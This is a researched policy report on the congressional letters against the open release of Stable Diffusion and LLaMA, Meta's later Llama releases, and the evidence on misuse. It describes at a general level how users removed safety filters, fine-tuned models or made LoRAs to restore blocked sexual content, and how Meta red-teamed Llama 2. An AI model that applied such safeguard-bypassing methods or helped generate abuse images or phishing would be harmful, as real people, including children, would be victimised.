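# The congressional letters against the open release of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

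## What did Anna Eshoo's letter on Stable Diffusion ask for, and what did Stability AI do?

In September 2022 Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, wrote to the White House asking it to act against the public release of Stable Diffusion, an AI model that turns a written description into a picture. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about LLaMA, a language model that had spread across the internet. Both letters concerned a developer's decision about whether and how to share a model's weights.

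Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own hardware. The programmer Willison explained at the time that Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures with accompanying text from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion such pairs. Emad Mostaque, head of the start-up Stability AI, told users that the training took 150,000 hours of processor time at $4 an hour, which comes to about $600,000, according to imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, a lightly edited transcript. Running the finished model costs very little by comparison. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, a user needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card, which many gaming computers of the time had.

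An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though Eshoo and most others in the dispute called such models "open source". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service. OpenAI's image model, DALL-E 2, was closed. Users typed descriptions into OpenAI's website and OpenAI's computers generated the pictures, so the company could refuse a request, withhold a picture, close an account or change the rules for everyone at once. Axios reported in September 2022 that OpenAI blocked violent images, pornography and pictures of celebrities.

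When a user runs downloaded weights, their requests never leave their machine. The developer can attach conditions to the download and supply a safety filter, a separate program that checks the model's output and blocks what it classifies as offensive or illegal, but the filter runs on a computer the user controls. The developer also cannot recall the model. Deleting the file from a website leaves every existing copy working, and nobody has to install a later, more restrictive version. Controls on an open-weight model therefore have to apply either before its release or to what individual users do with it.

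### The letter

Stability AI announced the public release on 22 August 2022. In an interview carried that week by the Taipei Times (2022), Mostaque made a political case for it, objecting to leaving control of such models to "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". About a month later, Eshoo wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ryan Khurana's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2022) dates her call to 22 September, which is probably when the letter became public. She may have signed it a few days earlier, because DataGuidance recorded that she sent her next letter on AI on 18 October but did not announce it until 25 October.

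According to the text kept by Vote Smart, Eshoo began her letter by saying that Stable Diffusion, unlike DALL-E 2, was available to anyone "without any hard restrictions". She wrote that in its first weeks, people had posted generated photographs of violently beaten Asian women in online chat rooms, and users of the message board 4chan had devoted several threads to pornography made with the model, some of it portraying real people.

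Eshoo then accused Stability AI, in the language of negligence, of releasing the model when it "knew or should have known" that people would misuse it, and said the company "took no discernable steps" to prevent this before release. Her main evidence that the company knew was a message Mostaque sent to users on the chat service Discord. He wrote that anyone who wanted to produce sexual or offensive pictures should "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released", and went on to say which GPUs (graphics card processors) would work. Eshoo described this as giving directions for misuse.

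Eshoo's charge that Stability AI should have foreseen the misuse holds up well. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records a report that the model had leaked on 4chan before its release date and that users there were making pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The entry is dated 17 August, five days before the public release. Mostaque later said that weights the company had shared with academics had leaked. Stability AI thus had the chance to see the misuse on a small scale before it released the weights to everyone. The Discord message is weaker evidence than Eshoo suggested, because Mostaque was talking about offensive pictures and her argument required him to have foreseen illegal ones. To connect the two, she applied "knew or should have known" a second time.

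Stability AI released the model under a licence that prohibited certain uses, and included a safety filter that was on by default. Eshoo's letter mentioned both, so the charge that the company took no discernible steps goes too far. She objected that neither could stop someone who wanted to get round it, and on this she was right. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had reported before she wrote that people had quickly built and released versions without the filter. Stability AI's own announcement described the filter as a way to remove pictures "that may not be desired by the model user" and added that its settings "can be readily adjusted", so it was never much of a barrier to users who wanted the blocked pictures.

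Eshoo wrote that the number of illegal pictures was "unknowable" because people were making them privately on their own computers. She thought it "both plausible and probable" that users had generated pornographic images of real people under 18, and that these had created a market. This was her most serious claim, but it was an inference, and in September 2022 she cited no case of either. Her guess about the images was reasonable, since users were already making pornographic images of real adults and anyone could run the same software unsupervised. She gave no support for her claim about a market. Later evidence bears on both claims.

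Eshoo was also guessing about Stability AI's motive. Based on press reports that the company was in talks to raise capital, she suggested that it had released an unsafe model to get funding. Stability AI later announced that it had raised $101 million, but that doesn't establish why it released the model, and Mostaque was publicly giving other reasons for open release.

Eshoo compared AI models with nuclear information and materials, which can produce energy or "horrible atrocities". She described both as dual-use, meaning they have civilian as well as harmful or military applications. US export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical data to foreign countries or persons, usually apply to dual-use technology. Eshoo argued that since the government already controlled some technical data as dual-use, it should look into controlling unsafe AI models in the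 same way.

The comparison to technical data is stronger than the nuclear one. A government can count and guard uranium, which is hard for a would-be bomb maker to get, whereas anyone who has a file can copy it for free. Export controls might have restrained the next release, but they could not have retrieved Stable Diffusion, which researchers at a university in Munich had helped create and which was by then on computers around the world.

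Eshoo ended with two requests:

- that Sullivan and Nelson address the release of Stable Diffusion and similar models "using any authorities and methods within your power, including export controls";
- that they brief her office on any further authorities the executive branch might need.

With the second request, Eshoo acknowledged that existing powers might not cover the problem. She did not propose a ban on open-weight models or define "unsafe" beyond the example of Stable Diffusion. The letter was a non-binding request from a single member of the House, and the White House could decline it.

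Eshoo supported wider access to AI. She commended Stability AI for its aim of "democratizing access to AI" and said she shared it, citing her leadership in the congressional AI Caucus and her legislation for a roadmap towards a national research cloud, a shared public store of computing resources for AI research. She thought that if more people could use and test AI this way, developers would have less incentive to release unsafe models. Her position is coherent, but it addresses a different need from Mostaque's. The operator of a research cloud decides who can use it and on what terms, whereas anyone can use downloadable weights, and any terms on their use are hard to enforce.

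### The delay of version 1.5

Stability AI released version 1.4 of the weights in August, and users were soon waiting for 1.5. On 10 October 2022 they asked Mostaque when it would appear. He first said that the developers had asked for more time because of "edge cases of danger", and that he had not pushed them to ask. He then gave a legal reason for the delay. Stability AI was taking over hosting of the model from CompVis, the Munich research group that had until then made its own decisions about the model, and had brought in lawyers to ensure it was "fully protected" when it released such models.

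Mostaque discussed Washington only after this. He said image models needed a proper and responsible release or things would get "very messy", and he gave Eshoo as an example. He said she was "directly attacking us" and wanted the company classified as dual-use technology and "banned by the NSA". He also mentioned action in the European Parliament and said Stability AI was working hard to avoid such an outcome.

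His account of her request was partly right. Eshoo had called the model dual-use and raised export controls, but she had not asked for a ban. "NSA" in her press release stood for National Security Advisor, Sullivan's title, as both DataGuidance and the Foundation for American Innovation spelled it out. Most people know the initials as those of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, so "banned by the NSA" suggests that an intelligence service was about to outlaw the software. Eshoo had not written to that agency, but the error spread, and later that month users arguing about version 1.5 were complaining that she had contacted "the NSA".

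Mostaque's answer is the best evidence that the letter affected what Stability AI did. He was the head of the company, and he was answering a direct question about the delay less than three weeks after Eshoo's announcement. His answer also fits the company's releases. Stability AI was still publishing other models, about one a week by his account, while holding back the kind that Eshoo had criticised. Yet he put the developers' worries and the legal work ahead of her, and blaming a hostile politician was a convenient way to explain the delay to impatient users. The letter was probably one reason among several, and nothing he said establishes that 1.5 would have come out sooner without it.

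### Runway's release and the takedown request

Later in October, Runway, a company that had worked on Stable Diffusion from the start, ended the delay by publishing version 1.5 without Stability AI's agreement. Runway posted it on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down. A Hugging Face staff member, julien-c, disclosed the request in a public notice, *Legal issue(s)*. He wrote that Stability AI had described the upload as a leak of its intellectual property, and he asked both companies to explain themselves publicly.

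Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion continued research already published by Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, the university that housed CompVis. He denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". In Runway's view, paying for the computing time did not make Stability AI the model's owner. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the takedown request without giving a reason in the thread, and Hugging Face closed the matter.

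The licence was one of two things in Runway's favour. Its terms, which a user quoted in the thread, gave everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to reproduce and distribute the model and its derivatives, including any model made by starting from the existing weights. According to the same user, version 1.5 was made by training version 1.2 further, so it counted as a derivative. But a right to distribute a derivative does not oblige a company that has made one in private to hand it over, so some commenters went too far when they concluded that nobody could steal any descendant of Stable Diffusion.

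Runway could release version 1.5 on its own because its researcher had helped make the model and it had the weights. To block the release, Stability AI would have had to show that it had exclusive rights or a contract requiring Runway to wait, and it made no such case publicly. Mostaque had already told users that even his own developers had contracts allowing them to release any model they worked on, "so legally, we can't stop them."

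Eshoo had treated Stable Diffusion as the product of one firm that the government could hold responsible. Stability AI had encouraged that impression by announcing the August release as its own. But in its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), submitted to the US Commerce Department, the company attributed the release of version 1.0 to CompVis and that of 1.5 to Runway, and claimed exclusive development only from version 2.0 onwards. Its head of public policy, Brooks (2023), had likewise told senators that Stability AI "took over the exclusive development" in 2022. This account serves the company's interest in avoiding responsibility for the early versions, but the dispute over 1.5 supports it. At least two other organisations were involved in the model in October 2022, and pressure that made one partner hesitate did not stop another from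 publishing.

The takedown request is weak evidence of Eshoo's influence. Stability AI based it on ownership, and the company had an ordinary commercial reason to object because it had paid for the training and a partner had released the result. Several commenters, after reading an article linked in the thread, decided that Eshoo was behind the whole affair, and one vowed not to vote for her. If the letter did prompt the delay, its practical effect was to hold back version 1.5 for a few weeks.

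### The training data of version 2.0

Stability AI did control the next model, version 2.0, which came out in November 2022. The company used an automatic filter to remove sexual images from its training data. This changed the model itself, unlike the safety filter on version 1.4, which a user could remove and still have a model that had learned to draw naked bodies. A model trained on few or no such pictures is bad at drawing them, with or without a safety filter.

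Mostaque gave his reason on Discord, without mentioning Eshoo. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual material), so one or the other had to be removed. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported the remark and the anger of users who called the change censorship. The logic is that a model that has learned what both children and pornography look like can combine the two, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot intervene after release.

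The evidence for Eshoo's influence here is circumstantial. The danger he described is the one behind her most serious claim. In the October answer in which he complained about her attack, he also said that the company was considering "what is the best data" for future models in order to avoid extreme cases, so he was thinking about training data and Congress at the same time. But the company was also under pressure from others. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) described the new version as an attempt to answer criticism in general, and Fortune (2023) later linked the restrictions on explicit images to reports of users making nude pictures in the likeness of celebrities. Criminal law on sexual images of children also gave Stability AI a reason to act, regardless of the letter. The record supports only the conclusion that the letter may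 have added to the pressure.

Version 2.0 also made it harder to produce pictures of celebrities or imitate named artists, which Mostaque said was unintentional. He explained that Stability AI had replaced the component that interprets the user's text, and that the new one had been trained on data with fewer celebrities and artists. Meyer thought it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid being sued.

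Stability AI loosened the restriction on sexual images on 7 December, when it released version 2.1 with "less restrictive dataset filtering", according to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). Users could also get around the restriction. Mostaque pointed out to his critics that they could restore sexual content by fine-tuning, which means training the downloaded model a little further on pictures of their own choosing. A group called Unstable Diffusion was already planning to raise money for models without restrictions, and people who had downloaded versions 1.4 and 1.5 could still use them.

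## What did Blumenthal and Hawley ask Meta about LLaMA, and what did Meta do?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, three months after Stability AI released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion. LLaMA is a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text so far. Meta trained it in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would consider requests for access case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. The licence barred commercial use. Meta wrote that it had set these limits "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

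Meta gave approved researchers the model's weights, so any of them could pass on a working copy. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the model on 4chan, according to The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*. The post was a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so Meta had no single website to take down.

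Meta did not change course, and said it would keep giving approved researchers access to the model. A spokesperson quoted in Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* defended the release as consistent with how the company had shared earlier models. In the same article, Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, pointed out that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. The smallest version was about a ninth the size of the largest.

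### The letter of 6 June

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, three months after LLaMA leaked. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its senior minority member. Their letter followed a May hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The copy that the U.S. Senate (2023) published has footnotes with sources for several of the claims.

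Blumenthal and Hawley conceded more of the case for open release than Eshoo had. They wrote that many experts "compellingly argue" that open access exposes a model's vulnerabilities to a larger community that can fix them. They accepted that having the full model allows research and testing that are harder on a closed one. They also warned that keeping AI expertise within a few companies could stifle competition and entrench large technology firms.

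The senators gave examples of abuse from both open and closed models: pornographic fakes made with Stable Diffusion, and malware, phishing and obscene text about children produced with ChatGPT, OpenAI's closed chatbot. They argued against open release because the developer of a closed model can respond to abuse by updating the model and controlling its use. They limited the claim to "this stage of technology's development". This is the strongest part of the letter, since Meta could no more control the copies of LLaMA than Stability AI could control those of Stable Diffusion. The argument assumes that the developer notices the abuse, but for the ChatGPT examples the senators cited the European police agency Europol and a news report, not OpenAI.

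The senators then charged that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread, given its minimal protections, and must have anticipated the abuse. Eshoo had used nearly the same words about Stability AI, and the charge is justified here too. By Mostaque's account, Stable Diffusion had leaked in the same way six months earlier, and Meta's own explanation for vetting applicants shows that it had considered misuse. But the senators went too far in calling the release "unrestrained and permissive", because Meta had restricted access to LLaMA, though the restriction failed within a week. They also hinted, without offering evidence that Meta had intended the leak, that the company did not mind it. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success.

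The letter ended with nine questions, which the senators asked Meta to answer by 15 June:

- **Before the release (questions 1 and 3).** What risk assessments did Meta carry out? How many researchers did it approve, how did it vet them, and what safeguards did it have against the weights spreading? What did it do in training to prevent abuse, such as fraud or cybercrime?
- **After the leak (2 and 4).** What had Meta done to limit the damage and to track where LLaMA went, including any takedown notices? Had it changed its policies?
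- **Future releases (5, 6 and 7).** Had Meta considered letting researchers use the model on its own computers instead of handing over the weights? Was there a level of capability or size at which it would not release a model? How did it weigh the risks, and would it publish a document like the system card for GPT-4, in which OpenAI described that model's dangers and its own safety work?
- **Personal data (8 and 9).** Had Meta trained LLaMA on anything from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, and when did it use their personal data for AI research?

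The senators only asked Meta for information, whereas Eshoo had asked the government to impose restrictions. Meta had no legal duty to answer, although some critics read the senators' letter as a threat.

### How the letter's claims hold up

The senators wrote that pornographic deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". They were probably right that most victims are women, but the headline they cited, from the magazine Fast Company, gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos online that were pornographic. The article also dates from 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion, and its figure covers videos, whereas Stable Diffusion makes still pictures.

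The senators used another headline selectively. Researchers at Stanford University had built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and soon withdrew it. The senators attributed the withdrawal to incorrect and troubling answers, but the headline in their footnote also cited rising costs. Their only other example of how people had used LLaMA was to write profiles and messages on the dating app Tinder. In June 2023, the case that LLaMA was dangerous rested mostly on what criminals might do with it.

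To show that Meta had done little to restrict LLaMA, the senators wrote that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, but that LLaMA would write it. LLaMA was a base model, meaning a language model trained to continue text but not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. OpenAI had given ChatGPT that further training. Meta AI had warned in its *LLaMA Model Card*, a short technical summary published with the model, that LLaMA "has not been trained with human feedback" and could therefore produce toxic or offensive text. The comparison therefore showed that LLaMA lacked this safeguard, rather than that a safeguard had failed. The senators could still fairly object that Meta chose to share a model at that stage, while OpenAI kept its equivalent to itself.

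The senators' harshest charge was that Meta appeared, in the model card and research paper, "not to have even considered the ethical implication" of public release. The model card has an "Ethical considerations" section, in which Meta acknowledged that the training data contained offensive material, said people should not use LLaMA for decisions central to human life, and listed misinformation among the risks. Meta also said the paper included tests for bias and toxicity. Meta had therefore not ignored ethics altogether, though the letter could easily give that impression. But the ethics section covers only what the model might write and how its users should behave. It doesn't address what would follow if the weights reached people Meta had not approved. The senators read the model card correctly on that narrower point, which was the subject of their letter.

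### Llama 2 as an answer

Meta does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have replied in private. Zuckerberg declined to comment, and at a staff meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Blumenthal did not mention a reply when he spoke about the letter at a hearing in late July.

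About a week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing to let businesses use the next version. Meta released that version, Llama 2, on 18 July. It largely gave up the restriction on access that had failed with the first version, dropping case-by-case vetting and offering the weights free for research and commercial use through Microsoft, Amazon, Hugging Face and others. Meta (2023) argued in its announcement that openness was safer because many developers could test a model and find its problems quickly. In place of vetting, it published a guide for developers and a use policy, which barred criminal activity, misleading representations and spam, according to Engadget's *Meta and Microsoft release Llama 2*.

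The larger change was in the model. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explained in *Llama 2* that Meta released both base models and chat models, and gave the chat models safety training. People chose the better of two answers, and Meta used their choices to train two scoring programs, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It then trained the chat model to produce answers that scored well. One of the paper's examples closely resembles the senators' test. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version wrote a plea from a stranded traveller who had been robbed, but the final version refused.

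Meta also had more than 350 people red-team the models by trying to provoke harmful answers, and then used those answers in further training. On the smallest model, successful attempts per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta held back the 34-billion-weight model, one of four sizes, because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently.

None of this applied to the base models, which anyone could also download. On a standard test, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and its chat version 0.01%. A fraudster who wanted to generate the kind of fake plea for money the senators described could use the base model.

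These publications answered some of the nine questions. Question 7, on how Meta evaluated risk and whether it would publish the results, got the fullest answer. The Llama 2 paper describes the safety training, red-teaming and test results at length, and is much closer to OpenAI's system card than anything Meta had published about LLaMA was. On question 8, Touvron and colleagues stated that the training data for Llama 2 included nothing from Meta's products or services. LLaMA's model card had already listed that model's sources, which were mostly web text, with none from Meta's products. The card had in effect answered question 3 too: Meta had filtered the web text for quality and had not trained the model to refuse anything.

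Meta answered other questions only partly. Llama 2 showed that Meta had changed its practices (question 4), but the company did not say whether the leak was the reason. It gave general reasons for sharing weights without saying when more limited access would be enough (question 5). It set no level of capability or size above which it would keep a model private (question 6), although the delay of the 34-billion-parameter version suggests that it would not release a model before testing it.

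Meta told the senators a good deal about how it had made its next model safer, but it left unanswered their questions about the leak that had prompted their letter. It disclosed that more than 100,000 people had requested access to LLaMA, but not how many it had approved or how it had vetted applicants. It also did not say whether it had assessed the risk of a leak beforehand, what it had done to trace the copies afterwards, or when it used personal data for AI research.

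The dates rule out the letter as the main cause of these changes. Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, according to Microsoft's *Llama 2 7b*, and the red-teaming took several months. The letter arrived only six weeks before the release. Meta also had a commercial reason to train the model this way. Touvron and colleagues wrote that no earlier open model was a suitable substitute for products like ChatGPT, and that training on human preferences made such products more usable and safer. OpenAI had set an example with its GPT-4 publications in March, and the Llama 2 paper credits OpenAI's work as the precedent for one of its safety tests. On 21 July, three days after the release, Meta and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on matters including safety testing, which Meta had reason to prepare for regardless of the letter.

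The letter could still have affected Meta's late decisions, such as holding back the 34-billion-parameter version or stating plainly that it had used no data from Meta's products. Meta mentioned neither Congress nor the leak in its announcement, and no public evidence connects those decisions to the letter.

### The hearing of 25 July

A week after Meta released Llama 2, Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on AI regulation. The U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the official record. Blumenthal's last question was about open models, and he named both of the models that had drawn letters from Congress. He said that a group had made a version of Stable Diffusion expressly to produce sexual images of people without their consent, and that Meta had put out LLaMA "with not much consideration of risk". He acknowledged that Llama 2 came with more documentation of its safety work, but suspected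 that "business decisions may have been driving its agenda".

All three witnesses worried about open release, to different degrees. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, had said earlier in the hearing that anyone could cheaply retrain a public model for a task such as trolling. His immediate remedy was to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". When Blumenthal returned to the subject, Bengio called himself a lifelong advocate of open source and made a narrower proposal, that the government define what makes a system dangerous and that developers evaluate new models against that definition before release.

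Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the closed model Claude, said that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited". He was concerned about models two to three years away, which he thought might help people make biological weapons. Like the senators, he stressed that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and he challenged supporters of open release to find safeguards that users could not easily remove. His concession about current models is more telling because it went against the interest of his company, which stood to gain if competitors stopped giving models away. It also undercut the letter, in which the senators had presented LLaMA as already dangerous.

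Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, focused more on who should be liable for the harm. He compared releasing a model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label telling customers not to put too much of it in one place. The seller would still be liable if someone built a bomb. A licence or use policy like Meta's is similar to that label. But the comparison depends on the product being extremely dangerous, and Amodei had just told the senators that existing open models were not.

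No developer of open-weight models testified, so nobody argued the other side. Hawley came closest to a counterargument when, on a different subject, he called control of AI by "just a handful of companies and governments" a "huge, huge problem". Restricting open weights would tend to leave control with those companies, as he and Blumenthal had acknowledged in their letter, but nobody at the hearing discussed how to reconcile the two aims.

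### Meta's releases from 2024 to 2026

For almost two years after the letter, Meta followed the pattern of Llama 2, publishing weights under its own licence and use policy, together with safety measures and advice. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) for Llama 3.1, for example, describes safeguards built into the model and others that developers could add around it. Developers who adapted the model to additional languages were responsible for doing so safely. Meta released Llama 4 on the same general terms in April 2025.

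The assurance about personal data no longer held for Llama 4. According to the *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, Meta trained the model partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its AI assistant. Meta disclosed this in the Llama 4 model card, eventually giving a partial answer to question 9, though probably not the one the senators had hoped for.

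Llama 4 was still the latest Llama in March 2026, according to *Llama (language model)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. By August 2026, Meta's website for developers listed a newer family of models, Muse, and an API, which lets customers' software use a model running on Meta's computers. Meta still offered Llama under the old kind of licence. The senators had asked in question 5 whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API, but this is weak evidence that their letter led to the change. The change came years after the letter, Meta released weights several more times in between, and it doesn't appear to have mentioned Congress when publicly explaining its release decisions.

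## How did supporters of open weights answer, and what does the evidence show?

Ryan Khurana published a reply to Eshoo's letter in October 2022, and VentureBeat collected five responses to Blumenthal and Hawley in the week they wrote to Meta. Three of the six critics worked in the AI industry. Stability AI had already made the case for open models to the two senators in May 2023.

### Punishing misuse instead of restricting models

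Khurana was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a generative AI company. Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, he argued that every general-purpose tool has harmful uses, and that the government should punish people who use a tool to commit crimes rather than restrict the tool in advance. He made an exception for tools designed to cause harm, but put Stable Diffusion in the same class as Photoshop. He also noted that the First Amendment protects many kinds of offensive and pornographic speech.

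Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, said much the same about LLaMA. He told VentureBeat that it is often better to regulate "uses of technology rather than the availability of the technology". But he also urged the government and AI researchers to develop rules for everyone who builds or uses large models.

But police have to find the offender first. People run downloaded models in private, and the developer cannot recall the model. Photoshop users also work in private, but they need skill and time. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and gets them removed, describes in *Harm without limits* (2026) how little skill or time an offender now needs. It says a technique called low-rank adaptation is driving the rapid spread of AI-generated abuse images. The technique creates LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a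 model produces without altering its original weights. An offender can make a LoRA on a home computer from a few dozen pictures of a child. The file works offline, and its maker can strip out any data that would help investigators trace it.

Punishment also depends on what the law covers. According to the foundation, a US district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, though not their production. A British bill that was close to becoming law in March 2026 would go further, making it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool for generating such images. That fits Khurana's exception for tools designed to cause harm. Police could then act against someone for trading an adapted model even if they had not found any images made with it.

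### How much did the releases add?

Manning also argued that LLaMA was not a great advance on existing models. It was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models, and not dramatically bigger than GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model. He and William Falcon both mentioned a new open model that they considered better than LLaMA. That model, coincidentally also called Falcon, came from a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates. William Falcon asked what the US government could do about it: "Tell the UAE they can't make the model public?" He runs Lightning AI and created an open-source tool for building AI models, so he had a commercial interest in keeping open models available.

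The Emirati model was new in June 2023, three months after LLaMA leaked, so it is not evidence that the leak added little at the time. GPT-NeoX is a fairer comparison, but Manning conceded that LLaMA was better. The Emirati model does support the narrower claim that, by the time the senators wrote, pressuring one American company could not keep models of this quality out of circulation.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more careful way to settle such arguments, based on marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. Its co-authors included Alondra Nelson, one of the two officials Eshoo had written to, and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which all had an interest in open release.

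The table applies the six-step test from Kapoor and colleagues to one claim from each letter. The answers on sexual images are theirs. They did not assess the senators' letter, so the answers on scams are this report's own, drawing on their criticisms of a 2023 study of phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away money or information).

| Step | Eshoo: sexual images of real people | Blumenthal and Hawley: scam messages |
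|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the threat? | Individuals or online groups make sexual images of people they know, or of celebrities | Low-skilled fraudsters have a model write messages, such as a plea for money from a supposed son |
| 2. How large was the risk already? | People used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one bot on the chat service Telegram made over 100,000 sexualised images of women | Fraudsters already wrote such messages themselves; the senators did not say how much harm they did |
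| 3. What defences existed? | Online platforms could remove the images, but little stopped people from making them | Email services and operating systems filter out suspicious messages, whoever wrote them |
| 4. What do open models add? | Users can adapt a model to depict a particular person, share it with non-experts and bypass its safeguards | A model that doesn't refuse; the senators did not show that its messages beat the filters or fool more people |
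| 5. How easy is it to defend against the addition? | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop, though websites can stop sharing versions made for this purpose | Email services can improve their filters, partly by using AI |
| 6. What remains uncertain? | How far safeguards can help while people still have the older models | Whether fraudsters prefer open models to closed ones, or to writing the messages themselves |

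Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people. Eshoo's claim therefore meets a standard that supporters of open models helped to write. The evidence the senators gave for their claim about scams doesn't meet it, but the risk may not be low. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that these gaps are a reason to do more research and don't prove the studies wrong.

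The result also depends on what the model is compared with. A model may add a lot to what people can do with Photoshop but very little to what they can do with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to bypass. The senators compared LLaMA with a version of ChatGPT that refused, and Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that such refusals are reliable. Their test also leaves out the benefits of release, so it is not enough to determine whether a developer should publish a model.

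### Spam and fraud

Vipul Ved Prakash, chief executive of Together, thought the senators' fears were unfounded. His company was building open models on a recreation of LLaMA's training data, and he had helped create a widely used spam filter. "It makes no sense to use a language model to generate spam," he told VentureBeat, because spammers had much cheaper methods. He also saw "little to zero supporting evidence of societal harms".

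His prediction about spam was wrong. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, which sells email security, to examine spam and fraudulent emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained software to recognise text from language models. To find out how often it was mistaken, they ran it on emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025, AI had written 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails used in business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

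These are shares of the emails that Barracuda's systems had caught, mostly addressed to people in countries where English is widely spoken. They do not measure how many people lost money. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human-written ones, but pressed readers to act quickly about as much. Spammers also seemed to be using AI to test which versions of a message got past the filters. Wei Hao, the lead researcher, said in Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails, not changing their strategies.

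Prakash's argument about cost has not held up either. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 7,700 people. Researchers searched the web for each person's email address and had a language model write a message based on the results. People clicked almost three times as often as they did on generic phishing emails, and personalising the messages cost very little. The advantage was about the same whether a person or a model had written the generic email. This suggests that the gain comes from tailoring messages cheaply to thousands of people, whereas Prakash had bulk spam in mind. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that automation can make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. It also found that fully automated emails worked 54% of the time, the same rate as emails written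 by human experts.

Language models also help defenders. The same researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, sort 381 emails, and it classified about 97% of them correctly without flagging any legitimate message.

The senators were therefore right that criminals would use language models for spam and fraud. But their letter was about open release, and the Columbia figures do not show whether open release contributed, because the software can detect that a model probably wrote an email but not which model. A spammer can also polish a badly written advertisement with a closed chatbot, which has no obvious reason to refuse. At a hearing in September 2024, according to Hendrix (2024), *Transcript*, Blumenthal listed voice-cloning fraud against the elderly and apps that make fake nudes among the harms already under way, but he too did not say whether open or closed models were responsible.

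### Sexual images of children and real people

The evidence on images is much stronger, and more of it concerns open models. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a 2023 paper from the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection organisation Thorn, examined child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on a set of forums. According to Kapoor and colleagues' summary, realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of this material, but most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models. So within a year of Eshoo's letter, there was evidence that people were using the model as she had feared, though not yet on a large scale.

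In December 2023 the observatory reported that LAION-5B, the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, itself included abuse images. The researchers looked for matches with the digital signatures of known abuse images and also analysed the pictures themselves, according to a report quoted in McHale's *AI from Google Stable Diffusion and others poisoned by CSAM* (2023). They found more than 3,200 suspected images (O'Brien and Hadero, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, 2023). Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) gives a figure of over 1,000, which probably covers only the confirmed ones.

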